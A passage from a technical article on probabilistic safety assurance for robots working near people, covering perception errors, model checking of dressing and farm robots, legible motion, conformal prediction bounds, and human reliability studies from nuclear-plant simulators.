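The robot can't identify the dangerous cycles by itself. Its software reports "ready" in 87.5 percent of cycles, and in about one in 44 of those the person is not ready. A second look might help if its errors are independent of the first look's errors. If the robot then moves only when both looks give "ready", it misreads an unready person 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. Harm is then possible in 0.12 percent of cycles, and in about 11 percent of runs of 100 cycles. But if the second look always repeats the first error, perhaps because a box is still hiding the person's hand, it doesn't reduce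 the risk.

With independent errors, the second look also increases the share of all cycles in which the robot keeps a ready person waiting, from 4.5 to 8.8 percent.

Suppose the specification lets the robot look either once or twice. With independent errors, Pmax is 0.6 percent per cycle and Pmin is 0.12 percent. Over 100 cycles they are about 45 and 11 percent, so the unspecified choice accounts for a gap of 34 percentage points. If the second look always repeats the first error, there is no gap, because the number of looks is still unspecified but no longer affects the probability of harm.

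The model so far assumes that a cycle ends safely if the robot waits. A real robot might instead keep looking until its software reports "ready", which can considerably change how often harm is possible. Suppose the robot has time for five looks before an unready person becomes ready, and a single report of "ready" starts it. If errors are independent, at least one of the five looks will be wrong with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Harm is then possible in about 2 percent of cycles, more than three times as many as before. If every look repeats the first result, the figure stays at 0.6 percent. Independent errors therefore increase the risk when any one look can start the robot, although they reduce it when the looks have to agree.

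### A robot that helps someone dress

Calinescu and colleagues use a similar calculation for a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. Their framework, ULTIMATE, connects models of different types and passes the results from one to another. The dressing system has four:

- A model in continuous time gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds.
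- A Markov chain gives the probability that the monitoring software correctly recognises whether the person is comfortable. The software can use a fast classifier, a slower and more accurate one, or the fast one with the slower one as a backup.
- Another Markov chain represents the controller that decides how often to use each option.
- A partially observable decision process represents the dressing itself. The robot sees the software's reading but not the person's true state, and chooses whether to dress the person quickly or slowly.

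The monitor's controller chooses classifiers according to how well the monitor performs, which in turn depends on the classifiers chosen. ULTIMATE turns both relationships into equations and solves them together.

The dressing model takes the monitor's accuracy from the monitoring model, which assumes that the person is comfortable half the time. If the software recognises a comfortable person 90 percent of the time, the checker therefore returns 0.45, the probability that the person is comfortable and the software is right. The dressing model doubles this to recover 0.9, then multiplies it by its own estimate of how often people are comfortable. Without the doubling, the result would keep the assumption of one half, which might not apply to the session.

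ULTIMATE found the policy with the lowest probability of failure in an average of 3.1 seconds on a laptop, so designers could compare many versions in an afternoon. But failure here means the robot doesn't pick up the coat or the person refuses another attempt after one goes wrong. Injury isn't included, so the policy that fails least often isn't necessarily the safest.

The model of the person is also very simple. The software checks once whether the person is comfortable, and the person's true state stays the same for the whole session. After a failed attempt, the robot can choose its speed again, but without a new reading. Someone who was comfortable might be upset after getting an arm stuck in a sleeve. An analyst could model this by letting a failed attempt change the person's state, and could add a new reading before each retry so that the robot could detect the change. Someone would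 have to measure the probabilities for both additions.

### A farm robot that uses ultraviolet light

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light to prevent mildew. The light can damage people's eyes. The robot works at night, but workers, visitors or children may still come near it. An earlier analysis had found that the danger is greatest when the robot moves from one row to the next and someone approaches from the side.

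The researchers modelled the person, the robot and its detector as three machines that move in steps on a shared clock. The person can enter a green zone more than 7 metres from the robot, a yellow zone between 3 and 7 metres, and a red zone within 3 metres. The robot pauses if it detects someone in the green or yellow zone. They count an injury if the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. This is cautious, because a brief exposure may do no harm.

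Three levels of awareness determine how likely the person is to come closer:

| Person | Approaches the robot | Enters the yellow zone | Enters the red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaware of the risk but cautious | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware of the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The detector also has three settings. A missing or broken detector never detects anyone. A normal one detects a person with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, while a high-performance one does so with probability 0.99 in both.

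Adam and colleagues report injury probabilities above 0.1 with no working detector and above 0.01 with a normal one. The normal detector cut the risk by a factor of about 10 compared with having none, and a high-performance detector cut it by about 100. These reductions correspond to levels 1 and 2 on an industrial scale for safety functions. Greater awareness also lowered the probability of injury, but the researchers conclude that it would not make the risk acceptable by itself.

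Multiplying the detector's miss rates would have given a different answer from the model's. With one independent detection attempt in each zone, a normal detector would miss a person with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, cutting the risk by a factor of less than 6. A high-performance detector would miss a person once in 10,000 cases, a far greater improvement than in the model. The model's result also depends on how long the person stays in each zone and whether the robot pauses in time.

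The study makes a reasonable case for buying a better detector, but each probability applies only to a chosen moment in a scenario where a person may approach. To estimate an accident rate, a farmer would also need to know how often people enter the tunnels at night. The comparison between training people and improving the detector depends on the awareness and detector figures, which the researchers chose as scenarios. The model also gives the detector a fresh chance at each step, but a real detector may repeatedly miss someone crouching behind a plant.

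The researchers could have left the person's movements unspecified and calculated Pmin and Pmax. Pmin would have been zero, because a person who is free to do anything may stay away. The gap between the two would then have equalled Pmax, so the researchers would have learned little more from it. The gap is more useful when the model limits people to plausible behaviour.

### Models that are too large to search

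Each new detail multiplies the number of combinations the checker has to cover, a problem called state explosion. If a model divides a workplace into 100 cubes, one person and one robot have 10,000 possible combinations of positions. Halving the sides of the cubes gives 800 cubes and 640,000 combinations, before the model includes what the person and robot are doing. This growth makes the false alarms from a coarse grid hard to remove.

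Checkers can handle very large models if they contain enough repetition, because the software stores repeated patterns once instead of listing every state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth wireless protocol that used several Markov chains with more than 10 billion states each. A model of an irregular workplace would probably contain less repetition.

Statistical model checking avoids the full search by simulating random runs until there is enough evidence about the property. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) present a tool that translates a robot's control software into a model for this kind of check. It works with ROS 2, a widely used system for connecting a robot's programs. The researchers used the tool to find problems in a robot arm's task in less than a second, and report that checking time grew in proportion to the model's size instead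 of exponentially.

Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can miss rare cases. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how rare the event is and how precise the answer must be. In the readiness example, where the probability is 0.6 percent, about 16,600 simulated cycles give a standard error of a tenth of the estimate. The robot cell discussed earlier had a joint failure in 1 of 100,000 entries, so the same relative precision would take about 10 million simulated entries. A test of 1,000 entries would miss the failure 99 times out of 100.

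Unspecified choices are also difficult to sample, because the simulator has to choose something at each step. If it randomly lets the readiness robot look once in half the cycles and twice in the others, it reports harm in about 0.36 percent of cycles with independent errors. This figure is neither Pmin nor Pmax, and it hides the 0.6 percent rate of a robot that always looks once. The analyst can simulate each policy separately, which is easy when there are two, but each further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of policies.

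## Making person and robot predictable to each other during operation

An analyst who builds a model in advance has to use average figures for people. The strawberry-farm study had separate figures for cautious and determined visitors, but nobody can know which kind will walk into the tunnel before the robot starts work. People also change, like the warehouse worker who learns to step out ahead of a robot. Some of the information a good forecast needs is therefore available only while the system is running. For this reason, some researchers want the robot to move in ways people can anticipate, to estimate what each person will do next, and to become more cautious when its estimates turn out wrong.

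### Movements that people can read

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups side by side. Roboticists call its movement legible if an observer can infer from the movement so far which cup is the goal. They call it predictable, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, if an observer who already knows the goal can infer the movement. Anca Dragan and colleagues formalised both ideas in 2013.

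Both definitions assume that people expect efficient movement. If the cost C of a path is its length, an observer who knows the goal G gives each path a probability in proportion to

exp(−*β* × C(path))

The shortest path is therefore the most predictable, and a larger *β* means that the observer expects efficiency more strongly. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backwards. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) gives a formula for this inference. After the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, each goal gets a weight of

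exp(−*β* × [C(S to Q) + C(Q to G)]) / exp(−*β* × C(S to G))

where the last two costs are those of the shortest routes. Dividing each weight by the sum for all goals gives probabilities. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), the weight at time *t* of a movement lasting *T* is *T* − *t*.

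The two measures can conflict. Suppose the cups stand 20 centimetres apart and the hand starts midway between them, 50 centimetres back. The robot wants the left cup. It can go straight there, or first move diagonally 10 centimetres forward and 10 to the left, then straight ahead. With *β* at 0.5 per centimetre, an observer would give the left cup these probabilities:

| Distance forward | Weight | Straight path | Bent path |
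|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4 | 62% | 91% |
| 20 cm | 3 | 78% | 95% |
| 30 cm | 2 | 93% | 98% |
| 40 cm | 1 | 99% | Over 99% |
| Legibility score | | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The bent path is only 3 centimetres longer and reveals the goal much sooner. But someone who already knows that the robot is reaching for the left cup, perhaps because they just asked for it, gains nothing from the detour and would consider the bent path only a fifth as likely as the straight one.

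*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent more effectively. However, a motion's legibility score still depends on an assumed observer. According to *SLOT-V* (2022), designers of such methods had mostly built their observer models by hand. A person watching from the side may not see a bend in the path that is meant to signal the robot's intent. When several people are in the room, a path that is clear to one may be ambiguous to another, a problem that *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) takes up.

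### Plans that reveal what comes next

People often know a robot's goal but not how it will get there. A robot that has to visit five stations can do so in 120 different orders. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the *t*-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions correctly infers all the rest:

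P(*a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*_T | start, goal, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Suppose three sensible routes of 10, 10.5 and 11 metres remain after the robot's first stop. With *β* at 1 per metre, the observer gives the shortest a probability of 51 percent. If the robot stops first at a different station, the remaining routes might be 11, 14 and 15 metres, and the shortest would get 94 percent. A 1-predictable planner would choose the second option, even if the whole trip is longer.

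Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 participants, who watched a simulated robot visit none, one or two of its targets and then predicted the order of the rest. People predicted best when the planner had assumed the number of targets they actually saw. Across the layouts, the model's probabilities correlated with people's success rates at 0.87. When people had seen two targets, however, the robot that planned for two (2-predictable) had no statistically clear advantage over the one that planned for one (1-predictable). The 2-predictable robot's odd opening moves also confused and frustrated people.

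In a second study, 14 people steered a toy robot that had to reach certain stations before a larger robot did. They succeeded more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable, and 12 of them preferred it to one that took the shortest route. The researchers had chosen the online layouts partly because the model predicted large gains for them, and they drew the second study's layouts from the same pool, so gains in an ordinary workplace would probably be smaller.

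### An observer who is unsure what the robot is doing

An observer may also be unsure which model the robot follows, meaning its goals, abilities and costs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use the example of an office robot that could be delivering coffee or mail. Suppose the observer is 95 percent sure that a coffee robot will turn left and 95 percent sure that a mail robot will turn right, but has no idea which errand this is. The observer has to average over the models:

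P(rest of plan | start of plan) = Σ P(rest | start, model) × P(model | start)

The probability of a left turn is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 50 percent. The robot's turn will surprise the observer about half the time, even though each plan is almost certain under its own model. A lamp that shows the errand would help, but planning a more typical coffee route won't help much.

The observer may also suspect that the robot is doing something else. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this suspicion with an extra model in which every route is equally likely. Suppose the observer gives this model a 2 percent chance and splits the rest evenly between coffee and mail. Suppose also that a long detour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a coffee robot, 1 in a million for a mail robot and 1 in 100 under the extra model. Without the extra model, the observer who sees the detour would be 99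 percent sure of coffee, and the detour would score as highly legible. With it, the observer would see an 80 percent chance that the robot is doing something else, perhaps malfunctioning. Exaggerated movement therefore makes the robot's goal clearer only up to a point. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiment to locate that point.

A robot can also avoid surprising people by acting as they expect, even when they expect it because of a false belief about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. In a shared workplace it may be a poor trade-off, because the person keeps the false belief and may act on that belief later.

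### Estimating what a person will do

The same mathematics works in the other direction. In the noisily rational choice model, a robot predicts that a person will choose option *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(−*β* × C(*a*)) / Σ exp(−*β* × C(*a′*))

where the sum covers all the options. With a very large *β*, the person always takes the cheapest option. With *β* at zero, every option is equally likely. The robot can treat *β* as a measure of confidence in its own model of the person and lower it when the person does something unexpected.

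Suppose a person can reach an exit by a 4-metre or a 6-metre route, and the robot predicts their choice using *β*, which sets how strongly it expects them to prefer the shorter route. The short route has a probability of 88 percent if *β* is 1 per metre, compared with 50 percent if *β* is 0. The robot starts out considering these two values equally likely, so it gives the long route a 31 percent chance. If the person takes the long route, Bayes' rule cuts the probability that *β* is 1 from 50 to 19 percent. Next time, the robot gives the long route a 43 percent chance and has to keep clear of both routes. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues applied this kind of confidence-aware prediction to collision avoidance in 2020.

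Setting *β* to zero, like the observer's extra model, makes the robot stop relying on its explanation of the person. This is a sensible response to surprise, but it doesn't supply a better explanation. The person may have avoided a wet floor that the robot had not detected. If so, the choice was perfectly rational, and the robot would have predicted it if its map had shown the spill.

### A bound on the prediction error

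Conformal prediction needs no theory of why people move as they do. Engineers record how far people strayed from the robot's predictions and use those errors to set a safety margin. For each recorded walk, they take the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment, and sort the walks by this error. With *N* walks and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

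*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

With 99 walks and a miss rate of 5 percent, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres and the robot must stay 0.8 metres from people, it plans to stay 1.4 metres from the predicted path.

If the next walk is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 errors are ordered by size. At 95 of those ranks, it is no larger than the bound. This holds even if the prediction software is poor, but the bound will then be large. With fewer than 19 walks, no finite bound can guarantee a 5 percent miss rate.

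The promise also averages over everyone who passes the robot, so if one person in 20 uses a wheelchair, the robot could fail every wheelchair user and still meet its 5 percent target.

### When people react to the robot

The next walk may well differ in kind from the recorded ones, because people respond to the robot. Suppose engineers record the 99 errors around a slow robot, find a small bound, and let the robot pass faster and closer. People now hurry or step aside, so the old errors no longer describe their behavior. New recordings give a new bound and so a new plan, which again changes how people walk.

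Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the bound in cautious steps. They start with one that is certainly large enough. After each batch of runs, they calculate a bound from the new data and add the most that people's errors could grow in response to the new plan. They assume that when the bound changes by 1 metre, errors change by at most *κ* metres. If the old bound was *r* and the data suggest a smaller one, *q*, the next bound is

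(*q* + *κr*) / (1 + *κ*)

With an old bound of 2 metres, a suggested bound of 1 metre and *κ* at 0.5, this gives a new bound of 1.33 metres. That is 0.67 metres less than the old bound, and people's reactions could add half of that reduction, 0.33 metres, to the suggested 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method kept at least about 90 percent of walks within the bound, as intended, while the bound settled near 0.78 metres. Recalibrating without allowing for reactions kept almost no early walks within the bound, and a fixed bound of about 0.54 metres did no better. Many of the missed predictions may have been harmless, because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car and the predictor was designed to ignore this. In a second simulation, with drones, the bound shrank from an overly cautious 8 metres to about 1, which let the drone make better progress toward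 its goal.

The guarantee depends on knowing *κ* and on having a safe bound to start from. Real people may not react so smoothly; someone might ignore a robot until it is a metre away and then jump. The correction covers how people react to a new plan, but not how their behaviour slowly changes as they get used to an unchanged one.

Other recent methods make different assumptions:

- Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, generates likely behaviour for new conditions with a generative model and allows for that model's errors.
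- Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, correct for changes of plan in teams of robots, without people.
- Some methods reweight old data to resemble new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of calculating the weights as a serious obstacle in practice.
- Adaptive methods widen the bound after a miss and narrow it after a success. They typically control only the long-run average, so the misses can cluster just after people change their behaviour.

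Adaptive bounds can also grow too large. In the crowd-navigation tests in *CoCoNav* (2026), a shift in behaviour repeatedly caused a standard adaptive method to produce an infinite bound, which leaves a robot nowhere safe to go. With either of two methods that kept the bounds finite, the robot reached the goal in every run of a test with eight pedestrians.

### Finding the errors that changed the outcome

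Many wrong predictions don't matter. A car's software may wrongly expect a distant vehicle to change lanes and drive on exactly as it should have. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, look for the errors that did matter by measuring regret, which compares what the robot did with the best it could have done had it known what people would do:

regret = highest P(*a* | what people did) − P(action taken | what people did)

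Here P comes from the robot's own planner. If the planner uses rewards, P increases exponentially with an action's reward, as in the choice model for people.

In one simulated scene, the robot car predicted that a stopped truck would drive off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively at an intersection. The gap in reward between the best action and the one taken was about the same in both, 11.4 and 11.7. Regret measured in terms of probability was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve, which reflects their seriousness better than the reward gap does.

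The researchers ranked 96 simulated scenes by regret and picked the worst 20. Only 35 percent of that list overlapped with a ranking by the ordinary distance between predicted and actual paths. Retraining the prediction software on 20 high-regret scenes lowered a collision score from 10.8 to 3.8 on similar scenes held back for testing. The score was 7.2 after training on 20 random scenes and 1.2 after training on all 76 available. This is encouraging, but the test included only three high-regret scenes, and average regret fell just as far with the random scenes.

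The measure also holds people's actions fixed. If the robot had braked instead of changing lanes, the drivers around it might have acted differently, so the "best" action in hindsight may not have worked. Engineers can calculate regret only after the event, so they can use it to find cases for retraining but not to give warnings during the event.

### Checking a dressing robot while it works

A robot can also check its safety requirements during a task. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe a system for a robot that helps someone put on a jacket. They model the task as a Markov chain with ten main states, including a possible snag, a request for help and an aborted attempt. Running a model checker during dressing could take too long, so they use one beforehand to derive formulas for the important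 probabilities. During dressing, the robot only has to insert its latest estimates into these formulas.

It updates each estimate by combining the starting value *p*₀ with the rate *m* seen in *k* observations:

*p* = [*c*₀ / (*c*₀ + *k*)] × *p*₀ + [*k* / (*c*₀ + *k*)] × *m*

The constant *c*₀ sets how much the starting value counts, and recent observations count more toward *m* than old ones. If the designers expect a snag in 10 percent of movements and set *c*₀ to 10, a weighted rate of 40 percent over the first 10 movements raises the estimate to 25 percent.

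The requirements include a less than 10 percent chance of aborting and at least a 90 percent chance of finishing. If the estimates breach a limit, the robot slows down, uses less force or stops. If there is a snag, it can ask the person for help, try a different path or abort.

Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of possible values, not in dressing trials. They found that reliable help from the person can make up for poor recovery by the robot, and vice versa. They say physical trials of the robot's basic responses went well, but leave the details to another paper.

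The formulas need checking before anyone relies on them. The simplified formula printed for unnoticed snags gives a negative probability for some inputs. The published model also lets the robot restart after aborting, so it will eventually finish no matter how often it aborts. A requirement to finish 90 percent of the time is therefore meaningful only if it refers to a single attempt.

### When to stop or ask

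A robot needs a rule for deciding when a situation is abnormal. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set an alarm for a two-armed robot. The robot scores how unusual each run looks, and the alarm sounds if the score is higher than nearly all scores from normal runs. With a false-alarm limit of 5 percent and 200 normal runs a day, staff should expect at most 10 false alarms a day on average. The paper warns that this limit may not hold once operators, equipment or surroundings change. Because the threshold is set using only normal runs, there is also no guarantee on how many real failures the alarm will miss.

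A robot may cause less disruption by asking the user before a task starts than by stopping halfway. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a robot assess its own competence from five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of its planning, the quality of its model and data, how well its task matches what the user wants, and its past experience. The paper gives detailed calculations for only the first two. A mismatch with what the user wants is an obvious reason to ask, but it is among the harder factors to calculate.

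The robot can also prepare for a person's failure. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who may drop a glass of water. The robot can carry the glass itself or keep a mop nearby, and its planner weighs the effort against the benefit. The test used simulated people. The robot earns the published reward for prevention by picking up any fragile object near a person, however capable that person is. A robot that applied this rule too readily would take away tasks that people can do and may want to keep doing.

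Stopping isn't always safe. A dressing robot that stops may leave someone with an arm caught in a sleeve, and a car that stops on a fast road creates a new hazard. Questions from the robot take time and attention, and people who hear too many may start agreeing without checking.

The robot should decide whether to ask the person by comparing expected penalties. Rafiq and colleagues assign a penalty of 10 to an unnoticed snag and 5 to the abort that follows it, 15 in total. Suppose a question has a penalty of 1 and the person fails to fix the problem one time in ten, leading to an abort. Asking then has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so the robot should ask when the probability of a snag exceeds 1.5 / 15, or 10 percent. If the person is tired and a question has a penalty of 4, the threshold rises to 30 percent.

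Designers chose the penalties in both the dressing and household studies, and neither study measured how much interruptions bother people or how often people answer wrongly. A robot that estimates risk very well could therefore still ask too often or too rarely.

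## Are the numbers for human error and machine perception good enough?

The dressing robot would ask for help when it estimated the chance of a snag at more than 10 percent, so a bad estimate would make it ask at the wrong times. Fault trees and Markov models also depend on how good their probability estimates are. Reliability engineers and formal modellers accept that many of these estimates are rough. They argue that somebody has to choose a design anyway, and that people who refuse to estimate a probability still act on an unstated guess.

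Critics reply that a probability for a misreading in an unfamiliar situation has no stable meaning, because a probability describes a share of similar occasions and nobody knows which occasions count as similar. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, make a milder criticism. They think human reliability methods suit practised, routine tasks, while the greatest risk probably comes from situations that are not routine. They cite Boeing's figures for 75 fatal airline accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. They object only to some uses of the numbers, and they credit probabilistic risk analysis with a significant part in making safety-critical industries safer.

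### Predictions compared with control-room crews

The most direct test of human reliability methods is the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014. Fourteen crews from one nuclear plant each handled four emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used methods including HEART, CREAM, SPAR-H and versions of THERP to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The researchers who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

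Two of the emergencies began when a tube burst in a steam generator, and two began when the steam generators lost their water supply. Each type had an ordinary version and a harder one in which some instruments failed or gave false readings.

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator in time | Ordinary | 1 of 14 |
| The same | Radiation readings missing and a steam pipe also broken | 7 of 14 |
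| Notice within five minutes that a valve is still leaking | Clearer signs appear only later | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Ordinary | 0 of 10 |
| The same | Two of three water-level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |

The first two rows partly support the critics. With the same crews and the same task, the failure rate rose from 7 to 50 percent when the readings were missing. A single error probability for "isolate the steam generator" therefore depends on how often that happens. If the readings were missing in one burst out of ten, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 1/14 + 0.1 × 7/14, or about 11 percent. An engineer can use a separate figure for each condition, but only if someone has anticipated that the readings might be missing.

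Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest predictions, those for the same task differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the burst tube and about ten for the loss of water. Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks correctly but hardly distinguished among the easier ones.

Many predictions for the hardest tasks were far too low. One team used ASEP, a simplified form of THERP, and gave a probability of 0.025 for missing the leaking valve. If that figure were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven missing it would be about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that crews following the emergency procedures would already understand the situation.

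Analysts could also be too pessimistic. The seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to save the steam generators all started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had followed a THERP rule that one failure makes the next more likely, but in the simulator the false water levels became easier to recognise over time. The ASEP team had estimated a 0.31 chance that a crew too late to save the steam generators would also be too late to protect the core. At that rate, all seven crews would still succeed about 7 percent of the time, so this error is less serious than the optimistic one.

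No method consistently gave estimates that were too high or too low. The NRC therefore warns against assuming that a particular method gives cautious estimates, an assumption regulators often make when they use one for a first screening.

The study leaves the figures for routine tasks largely untested, although calculations for robot cells use many of them. When none of 14 crews fails, the plausible range for the true probability of failure is about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions that differ by a factor of 1,000 can all fit this result.

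### Different analysts using the same method

In a second study, at a US plant's training simulator, nine teams of analysts applied four methods, with at least two teams using each. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports results for four crews of five operators in three scenarios. All four crews failed the hardest task, and three failed the second hardest. None failed the other two, though only three crews attempted the easiest.

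Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, though there was some confusion over which of the top two was harder. Teams that used the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of about ten of each other. Many again underestimated the failure rate for the hardest task. For the easiest task, a couple of estimates were much lower than the rest, which suggests that analysts disagree about how often people fail in good conditions.

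Even close agreement on a probability may not mean much. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found that teams sometimes gave similar probabilities for quite different reasons. Some thought more of the risk lay in understanding the situation, and others in carrying out the response. An engineer might improve the displays after reading one analysis and the controls after reading another.

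The analysts' choices explain much of the spread. For example, Liao and colleagues found that teams differed over when to assume somebody would notice and correct an error. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* also attributes such differences to unclear guidance. The spread was smaller than in the international study, perhaps because some analysts had learned from that study and because this time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Better guidance and access might therefore narrow the spread further.

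### From trained crews to people who work with robots

Some of these findings should apply to robots. Misleading instruments caused many of the crews' failures, and a robot's display can mislead its user in the same way. Analysts who overlook the work of diagnosing problems in a control room will probably overlook it in a factory too. They will also have no better reason to assume that one method's figures are cautious.

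The error rates are much harder to transfer. The crews were licensed operators who had written procedures, colleagues to consult and at least several minutes for most decisions. MammoBot's patients would meet the robot about once every three years, and the Tempe operator had only seconds to react. People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, whereas a worker who has passed the same robot a thousand times probably doesn't. The NRC cautions against applying its results directly even to maintenance at nuclear plants, and clearing a jam in a robot cell is closer to maintenance than to control-room work.

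Engineers need error rates from work with robots, but these appear to be scarce. Experiments on shared assembly tend to record completion times, stress and workload, which don't show how often people make a mistake per opportunity. Cameras might help measure this rate. *Automated Procedural Error Detection in Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly Using Vision-Based Template Matching* (Nassiuma, Hubbard and Goh, 2025) proposes checking a task for errors after it is finished, because subtle or cumulative errors can go unnoticed at the time.

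An automatic checker also makes errors, and these can outnumber human errors when human errors are rare. Suppose workers get 0.5 percent of steps wrong, and the checker catches 90 percent of these errors but also flags 1 percent of correct steps. It will report errors in 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.4 percent of steps, nearly three times the true rate. An analyst who has measured both of the checker's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one.

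### Why test accuracy may not hold at the next site

A robot's reports can become less reliable even if its perception error table is still correct. The robot that hands over parts misread an unready person as ready 20 percent of the time. When people were unready in 10 percent of cycles, about one in 44 of its "ready" reports was wrong. If a second factory has newer workers who are unready in 40 percent of cycles, the software, which recognizes a ready person 95 percent of the time, correctly reports "ready" in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent of cycles and wrongly in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent. About one "ready" report in eight is then wrong. The analyst can correct for this by measuring how often people are ready at the new site.

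The error rates in the table can also change with conditions at the site. The 20 percent might come from a test in which a tenth of the cases had low sun, with an error rate of 15 percent in good light and 65 percent in low sun. At a site with low sun half the time, the software would misread an unready person 40 percent of the time. Engineers could solve this problem with a separate table for each kind of light, but they would first have to know that light affects the error rate.

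Sometimes a test can't reproduce the conditions that matter. In 2009, a faulty radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, sent wrong data to the automatic throttle of a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam. The throttle supplied too little thrust, and the aircraft stalled. According to Feary and Roth, the airline and the manufacturer knew about this type of fault, but nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Ground tests alone could not have shown how often it would occur in flight.

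The robot's behaviour can also change the conditions. In the 2025 simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a bound on errors in predicting a pedestrian's movement failed for almost every early walk when it left out the pedestrian's reactions to the car.

Errors also repeat from one camera frame to the next, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. The Tempe software produced at least seven wrong classifications of one woman. For this reason, a million frames may contain far less evidence than a million separate encounters. If a test has *N* frames in total, with *m* frames of each person and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors in any two frames of the same person, it contains about as much information as

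*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent frames. Suppose engineers film 1,000 people for 50 frames each. The 50,000 frames are worth 50,000 independent ones if *ρ* is 0, about 1,960 if it is 0.5, and only 1,000 if it is 1.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result, engineers set this probability to 5 percent and solve for *p*. For large *n*, the answer is approximately 3/*n*, which is an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

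If the perception system misses none of the 1,000 people filmed above, the limit depends on whether the engineers count frames or people. Treating every frame as independent gives 3/50,000, or 0.006 percent. Counting people gives 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent, which is 50 times higher and much easier to defend.

Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in a million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. US aviation classes events that happen less than once in a billion hours as "extremely improbable", and showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours.

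To have a good chance of passing, the robot must also fail considerably less often than claimed. If its true failure rate is exactly one per million hours, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 74 percent.

All of this assumes that conditions stay the same. A software update or a new warehouse layout can change the failure rate, and engineers can then count earlier hours only if they can show that those hours still apply. Uber's cars had completed the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even if every circuit had been automated, with the same software and similar traffic, that record could not have ruled out a rate of one fatal crash every 17,000 circuits.

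Reliability engineers can address part of this problem by testing the pieces of an accident separately. In the robot cell discussed earlier, robot and person both failed in 1 of 100,000 entries. Testing that figure directly would take 300,000 failure-free entries, or 30 years at 10,000 a year. Showing that the robot misses no more than 1 person in 1,000 takes only 3,000 failure-free entries, and showing that people miss no more than 1 start in 100 takes only 300. But engineers can multiply the two results to estimate how often both fail only if the failures are independent.

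### Deciding with doubtful numbers

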